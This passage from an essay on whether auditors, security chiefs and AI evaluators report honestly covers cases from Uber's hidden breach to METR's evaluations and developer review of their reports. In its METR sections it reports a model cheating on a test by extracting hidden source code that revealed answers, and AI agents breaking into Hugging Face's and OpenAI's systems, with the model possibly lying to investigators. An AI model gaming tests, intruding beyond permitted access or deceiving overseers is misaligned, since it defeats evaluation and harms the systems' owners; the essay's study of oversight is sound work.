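In 2014 a hacker stole data on about 50,000 people from the ride-hailing company Uber. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, then began investigating how Uber protected its data. In 2015 Uber hired Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as its chief security officer, and he helped answer the FTC's questions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*, he testified to the FTC under oath on 4 November 2016. Ten days later, hackers emailed him that they had stolen more of Uber's data and wanted a large payment to delete it.

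Sullivan's staff quickly confirmed the theft. The hackers had records on about 57 million users and 600,000 driver's licence numbers. They had got in much as the 2014 hacker had, using access keys they found in Uber's code. Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out", and that people outside the security group were to be told that "this investigation does not exist".

Uber had a bug bounty programme, which rewarded outsiders for finding and reporting flaws in its systems. The Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025), the ruling on Sullivan's appeal, describes how he and his colleagues used this programme to disguise the ransom. They had the hackers sign a non-disclosure agreement that called the theft "research" into vulnerabilities and falsely stated that the hackers had not taken any data. Uber paid them $100,000 in bitcoin in December 2016,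 although they still refused to give their real names. Uber identified them the next month and made them sign again.

Uber was mainly buying the two hackers' silence, though it recorded the payment as a reward for finding a flaw. A bug bounty pays for information that a company can use to protect its customers. The silence may also have harmed others, since the hackers went on to break into another company, Lynda.com, and tried to ransom its data too.

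### How the truth came out

Sullivan told Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about the agreement. He didn't tell the general counsel, though he told other employees that he had. He also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, after the breach had shown that some of it wasn't.

Uber hired a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, in the autumn of 2017. Sullivan told him about the hack but claimed that nobody had downloaded any data. When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach. A new chief executive gains little by keeping his predecessor's secret and could lose a lot if it comes out later. Khosrowshahi was in a similar position to the officials in Hurwicz's example, who did better by exposing a bribery scheme than by joining it.

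In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means knowing about a felony and concealing it. On appeal, he argued that the agreement had given the hackers permission after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The judges answered that a person must have permission at the moment of access. They added that an agreement really meant to make the hack lawful would have described it accurately, but this one left out the download.

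The judges also worried that if a company could grant permission retroactively, as Sullivan argued, it could withdraw it retroactively too, and researchers who had tested a system in good faith might become criminals. Extortionists could demand retroactive permission along with their ransom.

Sullivan's other main argument was that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. The court did not decide this question. Uber accepted that it had such a duty, and the judges had no doubt that the jury would have convicted Sullivan for causing the company to break it. Employees of an AI developer could be in the same position. A law might require the company to report serious incidents without requiring any particular person to do so. An employee with no duty to report could then prevent the company's report by hiding an incident from its lawyers.

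Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison. Judge William Orrick gave Sullivan three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation*. The appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused to rehear the case that November. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026, according to its *Order List* (2026), so the conviction stands.

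Many security chiefs think Uber made Sullivan a scapegoat. The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict* reports that Judge Orrick asked why Kalanick had not faced charges and called him "at least as culpable". This doesn't make Sullivan's statements to the FTC true, but it matters for oversight because Sullivan's report reached the top of the company and Kalanick did not pass it on.

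### An accusation that nobody tested

In December 2020, SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks, disclosed that attackers had compromised one of its products. The SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, alleging that they had defrauded investors by not warning them about poor security. At that time, an observer might well have considered Brown a dishonest security chief, like Sullivan.

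Prager and Sarlitto (2024), in *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*, report that Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds in July 2024, including the claims that the company's securities filings were false. He let the SEC continue only with its claims that a "Security Statement" on the company's website was materially false.

At that stage of a lawsuit, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law. So most of the SEC's claims failed even with the facts it alleged taken as true. The claims about the Security Statement survived, but the SEC had not yet had to prove them.

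It never did. The two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed on a settlement, but in November the SEC dropped the case. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says only that it did so "in the exercise of its discretion". Under the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), the agency can't sue SolarWinds or Brown again over the same conduct, and they gave up any claim to their legal costs.

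SolarWinds called the dismissal a "welcome vindication", according to The Record's *SEC voluntarily dismisses SolarWinds lawsuit*. That goes a little too far. Freshfields' *SEC seeks dismissal of cybersecurity disclosure case against SolarWinds* points out that the SEC's new director of enforcement signed the dismissal herself in place of the lawyers who had run the case, which the law firm considers highly unusual. The SEC may have thought its evidence was weak, or its new leadership may have had other priorities. If it was the latter, the dismissal doesn't show whether the Security Statement was accurate. But the burden of proof was on the SEC, so counting Brown among dishonest security staff would treat an accusation as proof.

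### Compliance reports from a template

Companies that buy software often ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, which is an accountant's report on the seller's security controls. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report covers how they worked over a period. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, says its AI software lets companies get these reports in days instead of months. Investors valued it at $300 million.

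Delve is a company that helps customers prepare for compliance audits. Anonymous people at several of its customers accused it of faking the audit process in a post published on 18 March 2026, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026). They say that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions, and that audit firms then signed the reports without checking anything. If so, Delve decided the results of audits it was helping customers prepare for, and the audit firms gave false sign-off on a large scale.

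The accusation rests partly on a leaked spreadsheet with links to Delve's audit reports. Anyone with the address could open it, and in late 2025 somebody emailed a few hundred customers to tell them so. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, DeepDelver's investigation found that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. The leak also reportedly included 259 Type II reports, none of which recorded a security incident.

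Auditors' opinions follow standard wording, and small software companies that use the same platform and adopt the same policies would have similar reports even after honest audits, so identical text doesn't prove fraud. Similarity is more suspicious in the parts that should differ, such as the description of each company's systems and the results of the auditor's tests. The most serious allegation is that the conclusions existed before an auditor had looked at any evidence, which a shared template can't explain.

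The 259 clean reports are damning if serious incidents are fairly common among start-ups, but only mildly suspicious if they are rare. A Type II report has to disclose only fairly serious incidents, such as those in which a failed control let an intruder in. Suppose each company had a 1% chance of such an incident during the period its report covers. The chance that all 259 would honestly report none is then 0.99²⁵⁹, or about 7%. If each company had a 5% chance of an incident, the chance of 259 honest clean reports would be about one in 590,000.

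In DeepDelver's more detailed first-hand account, Delve offered the writer's company a SOC 2 package for $15,000, then cut the price to $6,000 when it realised it might lose the sale. At the lower price, Delve also included certification under ISO 27001, an international security standard, and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone towards the test, that would have been $30 an hour. Some plants in Gujarat likewise paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost.

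The author says that Delve's platform supplied ready-made minutes for board meetings that never happened, along with ten standard risks that a company could adopt as its own risk assessment. It also let customers publish a "trust page", a public list of their security measures, before doing any work. The page listed a penetration test, although the author says the company had received only an automated scan.

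The author also admits that the company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them, and that the misleading trust page helped it win business. This admission makes the account somewhat more credible, since people seldom invent facts that embarrass them. It also means that some of Delve's customers were not simply victims, because they wanted a certificate more than an inspection.

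Delve denies the accusations. It first described itself as an automation platform that gives auditors templates and doesn't produce their reports, according to Development Corporate, a business blog. The blog contrasts this with internal screenshots, also from the whistleblower, that appear to show a project called "Audit Automation" and a report generator named after one of Delve's founders. The founders later said, in a reply quoted by Observatorio Global UDLAP, that a "bad actor" had bought Delve's services under false pretences, taken internal data and mixed it with fabricated claims. If someone did steal internal data, at least some of the leaked material is genuine, and the dispute is partly about how to interpret it.

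DeepDelver says that two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient, handled more than 99% of Delve's customers over six months. Development Corporate reports that Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve. An investigator could settle much of this by checking when the auditors received each customer's evidence and when someone wrote the conclusions. An independent tester could also visit 30 of the customers to check whether the controls in their reports exist.

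### What has happened since the accusation

Delve's business partners reacted first. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, quietly dropped it. Sherry's *The Delve Scandal* says other technology companies also distanced themselves. These reactions show that Delve had become a liability to its partners, but not that they had verified the claims.

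Delve's customers may be worse off than Delve. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that, if the certificates are flawed, the companies that relied on them may face regulators and lawsuits. Under the deterrence condition, a penalty that falls on the customer does not deter the auditor unless the customer can recover the money.

About a month before the accusation, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* described reports that auditors were signing within days or weeks. It warned that an auditor's independence is in doubt if he accepts work from a platform that promises its customers favourable results, and that he can be liable for false claims made on his behalf. It quotes an accountant who said people should report to the state board of accountancy any firm that doesn't follow the standards.

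State boards can threaten these auditors' licences, because only licensed accountants may carry out SOC 2 examinations under state law, as Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* explains. No one has that power over most AI evaluators. But the boards depend heavily on complaints, and a customer who is happy with a quick, clean report has no reason to complain. No court, state board or federal agency appears to have ruled on the accusations against Delve.

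### Cheat sheets for penetration testers

Penetration testers also sit exams, and clients who can't judge a tester's work rely on the results. In the United Kingdom, the best-known exams come from CREST, a non-profit body whose members are security companies. In August 2020, somebody used the code-sharing site GitHub to post hundreds of files that seemed to come from NCC Group, a large British security company and CREST member. Some appeared to be "cheat sheets" for CREST's exams.

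CREST first said that the files were mostly NCC's internal training material, with a small amount of old exam content that CREST no longer used, according to Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*. After a second leak, CREST suspended two of its exams for up to a month while it reviewed them, according to Vumetric's *CREST cancels two UK infosec accreditation exams* (2020).

A full inquiry took a year, with help from the government's National Cyber Security Centre. PortSwigger's *Security consulting firm insists no student gained an unfair advantage* reports that investigators considered only 25 of the files problematic and traced the matter to two occasions between 2012 and 2014. They never found out who posted the files.

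NCC Group (2021) accepted that a small number of its staff at the time had broken CREST's code of conduct and a non-disclosure agreement. It stressed that the inquiry had found no evidence that the company knew of or approved the breaches, or that any NCC candidate had gained an unfair advantage.

The inquiry established that some testers shared exam material they had promised to keep secret, but not that anyone passed because of it. Evidence of an advantage would be hard to find after six years or more, even if there had been one. NCC is an interested party, though CREST's findings support its account. This is a much smaller matter than the exam cheating at EY or KPMG.

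In May 2021, CREST said that its independent investigator's report would remain confidential because it had promised to protect the people who gave evidence. Vumetric's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021) describes testers who feared that CREST was covering up the scandal. That August, CREST published a final statement along with its own report.

A promise of confidentiality can persuade witnesses to speak, especially in a small profession where they may later need a job from the company they are talking about. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the published summary matches the evidence. CREST had particular reason to expect suspicion because the company at the centre of the inquiry was one of its important members. An "auditor of auditors" for AI that relied on fees from a few large evaluators would face the same suspicion.

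### Responders who worked for the attackers

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Companies hit by it often hire incident responders to repair the damage, and sometimes negotiators to bargain with the criminals. In 2025 American prosecutors charged people in both jobs with carrying out ransomware attacks.

The Record's *Cyber incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks given 4-year sentences* reports that Ryan Goldberg, who worked for the incident response firm Sygnia, and Kevin Martin, a negotiator at DigitalMint, attacked companies between April and December 2023. They worked with a third man, Angelo Martino, and used a ransomware service called ALPHV or BlackCat. Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025, and a judge in Florida later sentenced each to four years in prison.

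Martino pleaded guilty in April 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* (2026), he had also given the attackers confidential information about victims who were relying on him as their negotiator, so that the attackers could demand more. He too has since received a prison sentence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims* reports that authorities have seized $10 million of his assets.

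The attacks were ordinary extortion by people with unusual skills. Martino's conduct as a negotiator is closer to the problem of dishonest inspectors, because it is the hidden deal Tirole described. Suppose a victim is willing to pay up to $1 million and the attackers would settle for $400,000. A negotiator who tells them the victim's limit can raise the ransom by as much as $600,000 and take a share. The victim sees only that the talks went badly, which can also happen with an honest negotiator.

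Three guilty pleas can't show how common this is, and nothing suggests it is typical of the profession. The cases do show that technical skill and a respectable employer are not evidence of good character. AI red-teamers may also know about weaknesses that criminals would pay for, so a developer has reason to worry about what red-teamers do with their findings as well as whether they report them.

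### Security staff who publish what they find

A list of scandals leaves out people who did their jobs honestly. Security also has a stronger tradition of exposing faults than accounting does. Researchers who find a flaw in widely used software normally tell its maker first and then publish the details, a practice called coordinated disclosure. CVE, the public catalogue of such flaws, gained about 40,000 entries in 2024.

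Researchers also set deadlines so that a company can't keep a flaw secret by doing nothing. Project Zero, a security team at Google, has for years given companies 90 days to fix a flaw. If they miss the deadline, the team usually publishes the details, and the same policy applies to Google's own products. Auditors don't have comparable freedom to publish what they find, because they are bound by client confidentiality.

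The practice of publishing flaws is good evidence that many security researchers like to expose faults, but they also have incentives to do so. A published flaw brings the finder a reputation and sometimes a bounty, while the embarrassment falls on another company. A penetration tester hired to test a client's systems usually signs a confidentiality agreement and publishes nothing. Her position is closer to an auditor's, and the CVE catalogue can't show how truthfully she reports.

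Staff who report their own employers are better evidence, because they have much more to lose. Under the False Claims Act, an American who knows that a company has cheated the federal government can sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of any money it recovers, usually 15% to 30%. A contractor that wins government work by overstating its security can break this law even if it is never hacked.

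Brian Markus, a former head of cybersecurity at the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, sued the company in 2015 for allegedly misrepresenting how well it met the government's security requirements. The company settled for $9 million in 2022, and Markus received $2.61 million. Two members of the cybersecurity team at the Georgia Institute of Technology brought a similar case. The government alleged that the university had given the Defense Department a security score of 98 for a computer system that didn't exist. The university settled for $875,000 in 2025.

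Both employers settled without admitting liability, so these allegations are no better proved than the SEC's claims about the Security Statement. The cases do show that some security staff will accuse their employers of misreporting when the law gives them a way to do it. The reward may not have been their main reason, and Markus waited almost seven years for it. The law also applies only where federal money is involved, so an evaluator who learns that an AI developer has misled its private customers could not use it.

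### When honesty carries a legal risk

The deterrence condition assumes that an honest report costs the evaluator only what she would have gained by lying. But a report can also bring her legal trouble. Let L be the average legal cost she expects from telling the truth. Misreporting then pays when

G + L > p × F + c

In the earlier example of an auditor with $100,000 to gain, a 20% chance of detection was enough to keep her honest. If an honest report also carries a 10% chance of a $200,000 legal bill, L is $20,000 and the break-even chance of detection rises to 25%. Back-checkers would have to expose a quarter more lies to offset the legal risk.

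According to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*, industry leaders feared that the SEC's approach in the SolarWinds case would "weaponize" honest internal assessments and discourage security chiefs from documenting weaknesses. A company can't fix everything at once, so an honest list of its weaknesses will nearly always include some it hasn't fixed yet. After an attack, that list is evidence against the company because it shows the company knew about those weaknesses.

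A security chief who fears legal consequences can discuss a weakness by phone, describe it vaguely or decide not to look for it, all without leaving a false statement for an investigator to find. Deciding not to look may not even count as misreporting. Legal risk can therefore reduce both the chance of finding a fault and the chance of reporting it, the two factors in DeAngelo's definition.

Sullivan's conviction caused similar alarm, with less justification. Judge Orrick received 186 letters supporting him, at least one signed by more than 50 security chiefs. Some of the writers said they were afraid of going to prison for doing their jobs, but Orrick doubted that they understood the facts. Sullivan's crime was hiding a breach from an agency that was already investigating Uber, and he would not have faced these charges if he had reported it. His case raised the condition's F, the penalty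 for concealment, whereas security chiefs feared that the SolarWinds case would raise L.

Nobody has measured which fear had more effect. Sullivan's lawyer told the court that his client's case had pushed companies to disclose more, even where the law did not clearly require it, while critics of the SolarWinds case predicted that security staff would write less down. Both were advocates, the lawyer for his client and the critics for the security profession. They could both be right, because a company might send regulators more reports while keeping less detailed internal records. Regulators would then hear about more breaches but have less material to check the reports against.

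Outside researchers face another kind of legal risk. American law makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorization, and a company embarrassed by a flaw might accuse the person who found it of doing so. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under this law, but a later administration can withdraw that policy. Bug bounty programmes help by inviting researchers in beforehand, but the Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether such an invitation counts as legal permission. Researchers who want to test an AI model without its developer's agreement have even less protection.

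These cases suggest that the law should punish a false statement to a regulator much more harshly than an honest record of a weakness, and that people need to know beforehand which of the two they could be punished for. Sullivan now tells other security chiefs to demand transparency from their companies, and to quit if the company ignores them. Quitting would protect the security chief, but unless she also tells someone outside the company, it removes the one person who was trying to pass the finding on.

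## What is known about the people who evaluate AI

The evidence about AI evaluators' honesty is indirect and mostly describes their working conditions, such as who pays them and what they may publish. None of the evidence below includes a rate of misreporting that can be compared with the one from Gujarat.

### One test, three results

Such a rate would be hard to measure, because evaluators can honestly make many different choices. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI agents, faced such a choice when it tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. During the test the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted these attempts.

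| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. A less scrupulous evaluator could have published only one. A developer might prefer the low figure when arguing that a model is safe and the high figure when selling it. Someone who repeated the test to check the result would probably see the same spread, but still couldn't tell whether the evaluator had been honest in choosing which figure to publish.

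### Who chooses and pays

Outside evaluators of the most advanced models mostly work by invitation. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says that developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The company being assessed therefore decides when the assessment happens and how deep it goes. The forum lists independent judgement among the marks of a good assessment. It also acknowledges that few organisations can do the work and that the field needs a sustainable source of funding.

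According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all of its outside assessors payment, in money or free use of its models. Some assessors decline it, and it never depends on the result, so OpenAI isn't directly paying for a favorable one. But a financial auditor's fee doesn't normally depend on a clean opinion either, and in DeAngelo's theory the prospect of next year's fee tempts her to favor the client.

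METR is funded mainly by donations, and refuses them from employees of the leading AI companies. It takes no money from AI companies, so it has no fee to lose. It isn't short of funds, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. However, it accepts free use of the companies' models, for both research and evaluations.

METR could lose its access to developers' models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, and METR produced 12 of them in partnership with a developer. The other three covered Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, that anyone can download and test without permission. An evaluator can also test a closed model once it is on sale, but by then the developer has decided to release it.

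The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models with public money, so it doesn't depend on developers for income either. It also helps fund METR. When the institute set out its approach in 2024, it said that it was not a regulator, and that it would keep test details confidential and publish only selected results. It too relied on companies to grant early access voluntarily. That reliance gave it a reason to please developers despite its public funding, and a government may also have its own reasons to keep a finding quiet.

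Anthropic has since set out a stricter standard for its evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says that they shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The update names METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as current evaluators. Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, whereas the Gujarat reform took that choice away from the plants.

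### What evaluators see and must keep secret

Developers disagree about how much an outsider should see. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors the minimum information they need and protecting trade secrets such as training data. OpenAI gives assessors models intended for the public by default, and deeper access when it considers this necessary. Some assessors have received versions with fewer safeguards, or the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). In October 2026, Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's, so that outsiders could understand its systems nearly as well as its own staff do.

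These differences affect honesty as well as skill. An evaluator with minimal access can report only on what the developer chose to show her, so her report may be truthful and still leave out what the developer withheld.

The forum also describes something close to a back-check, in which an outside assessor reruns a developer's tests, concentrating on results that are surprising or close to a danger threshold. This would test the developer's honesty but not the assessor's, which someone else would have to check. The forum warns that a full rerun is expensive and that models don't behave identically each time.

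Evaluators usually promise secrecy in return for access. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published, confidential information includes the terms of the contract and anything an assessor creates or discovers by using an unreleased model. An assessor needs OpenAI's written approval to publish research based on this work. A model counts as unreleased if the public still can't use it when the assessor wants to publish. Under these terms, findings about a model that OpenAI considers too dangerous to release could stay confidential longer than findings about one it releases.

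Another excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and permits disclosures that a law or court requires. An evaluator bound by that clause could give her results to a regulator who had the legal power to demand them, but she might not be allowed to volunteer them.

Evaluators also impose secrecy on themselves. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by code names such as "playful-panda". New staff practise answering sensitive questions in mock interviews. They learn not to base comments about developers on private information, and they learn that even confirming that METR lacks access to something can reveal information.

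Developers would probably share little without confidentiality rules, and an evaluator who keeps a secret she promised to keep isn't misreporting, because she doesn't owe the public a report. But only the researchers working on an evaluation can see what the model produced, so if one of them softened a finding, few colleagues would be able to notice.

### Who decides what the public reads

The forum calls for protocols on sharing findings, but doesn't say who should approve what an assessor publishes. In practice, the developer has often had this role. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about the models GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

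In the June report, METR said it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the report only for confidential material, and that it hadn't changed its conclusions or tone in response to the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

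The known cuts seem minor. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed what it had removed from its report on GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He said that none of this affected the conclusions. That is plausible, but readers can't check it because they can't see the missing passages.

METR obtained better terms for a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies had no right to approve the final report, but they could redact private information about themselves, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR telling the public.

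When companies can withdraw from a study without the public knowing, the published reports can be misleading even if each one is true. Suppose an evaluator assesses ten companies and finds serious problems at three, two of which withdraw. The public sees eight reports, one of which describes serious problems, so the rate appears to be 12.5% instead of 30%. People can't penalize a company for withdrawing if they don't know it took part, whereas investors can lower their valuation of a company they suspect of hiding a cyberattack.

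METR also described how its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its work. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Leaving out a claim you can't defend is good practice, but an evaluator might demand more evidence for unflattering claims than for flattering ones, and readers of the finished report can't check whether it did. METR stands by its conclusions, and an organisation trying to deceive its readers would be very unlikely to volunteer all this.

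Later in the year, METR's agreement with Anthropic explicitly gave METR the right to say whether redactions mattered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

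METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is some evidence that METR will publish unwelcome conclusions about a company it depends on for access. But it is only one case, and the public would not see a disagreement that an evaluator kept to itself.

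Honesty alone doesn't make such a report checkable. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers also depend on its judgement. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. She thinks the science is still too immature for outsiders to simply "verify" companies' safety claims.

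### An investigation on OpenAI's premises

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, according to Fortune (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

| Matter | Terms |
|---|---|
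| Investigators | Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation |
| Time on site | Six days over three visits; the original plan was two days |
| Payment | None, but METR used about $400,000 worth of free model access |
| Scope | Seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July |
| Outside the scope | The agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's safeguards and its planned fixes |
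| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, all supplied by OpenAI |
| No access | The main model involved, and direct access to OpenAI's data |
| Publication | METR could describe the scope and terms; OpenAI could remove any other private information |

Because OpenAI supplied the evidence, METR had to check whether anything important was missing. The first set of about 285 transcripts was incomplete, and OpenAI provided a much larger set after METR pointed this out. METR then picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. This was a good check on the transcripts, but it relied on a record of the message board that OpenAI had also supplied.

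Three people couldn't read all the material in six days, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR didn't catch the model lying, but said it couldn't rule out that the model had lied.

OpenAI also influenced the public report. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. In June, by contrast, it had said that OpenAI's review led to no changes of tone. The edits may have corrected an unfair impression or softened a fair one, and readers can't tell which without the earlier draft.

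METR explained its caution by saying it worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It said this worry had affected some of its judgement calls. In terms of the deterrence condition, an evaluator with this worry has something to gain from softening a report, as does an auditor who fears losing a client, but part of the evaluator's gain goes to the public. Her conscience may not hold her back, because she can believe, perhaps correctly, that a gentler report today will let the public learn more later.

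### A benchmark with an undisclosed funder

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a non-profit research group that measures AI progress, published FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems written by experts. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than about 2%. Epoch disclosed only after that announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about the funding.

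Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the time of the o3 announcement. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on them.

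Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work. It also explained publicly who owned the problems, and said it would withhold the solutions to 50 of them from OpenAI. Withholding solutions is a better safeguard than a verbal promise, because a model that had learned the other answers should do noticeably worse on those 50.

Epoch hid a financial tie, which is different from publishing a false score. Whether its silence was misreporting depends on whether it owed contributors and readers the information. Epoch accepted that it should have told its contributors. There is no sign that it bent results to suit its funder, OpenAI. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and reported a score of about 10%, far below OpenAI's figure. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI lied, since the released model differed from the version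 OpenAI had tested earlier, and the two tests used different problem sets and amounts of computing power.

### Bias audits that employers commission

New York City's AI auditing law relies on auditors paid by their clients. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's rules disqualify any auditor who helped develop or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor.

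The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer with a low ratio can keep using the tool. But publishing a low ratio could invite a discrimination lawsuit, which gives the employer a reason not to publish it.

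In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The 18 are less than 5% of the total, but this isn't a compliance rate, because the law applies only to tools that largely replace or heavily influence human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs qualify. A missing report could mean that the employer broke the law or that the law didn't apply, and the paper's title refers to this uncertainty.

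The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department had relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years, perhaps because rejected candidates seldom know that software was used in the decision.

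Neither count measures how honest the auditors were, since nobody repeated their calculations. The comptroller's review did check the regulator's work, and the difference between one case and 17 shows that a low number of recorded violations can be weak evidence of compliance. The law's main weakness seems to be that employers can decide they don't need an audit or don't have to publish one, which is a problem even if auditors are honest.

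### Raters who hand their work to chatbots

The paid raters whose judgements train AI models can misreport too. A rater who clicks at random or copies a chatbot's opinion falsely presents the answer as her own judgement. The best-known measurements of this come from similar online work that involved writing.

In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke records and software trained to recognise machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a chatbot. In a follow-up study, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers who were given no instructions about chatbots had used one. Asking workers not to use one, and making it harder to copy and paste, cut this rate by about half.

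A later survey suggests that the habit has lasted. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero reported in 2025 that 34% of their participants on another platform, Prolific, admitted using AI to answer open-ended survey questions. The methods differ too much to establish a trend, and other participants may have used AI without admitting it.

These rates may not apply to raters. Choosing the better of two answers takes one click, so a chatbot saves less typing than it would in a survey, although it can save the rater from reading two long answers. Developers may also supervise their raters more closely than academics supervise survey participants. But even a modest rate could matter, because raters who consult the same chatbot tend to make the same mistakes. If 30% of raters do so and a developer takes the majority view of three, then in 22% of comparisons at least two of the three will have consulted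 the chatbot, and the chatbot's output will usually decide the result.

The chatbot may well be more accurate than a tired person, but the developer would still lose the independent human judgement it was paying for. The developer might also mistake the raters' agreement for confirmation.

### Honest mistakes

A rater can also approve a wrong answer because she believes it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks. Automation bias is the related tendency to assume that a machine is right and pay too little attention to evidence that it is wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that even highly trained evaluators may start out believing that a model is very capable, because "why else would they be being paid to evaluate it?"

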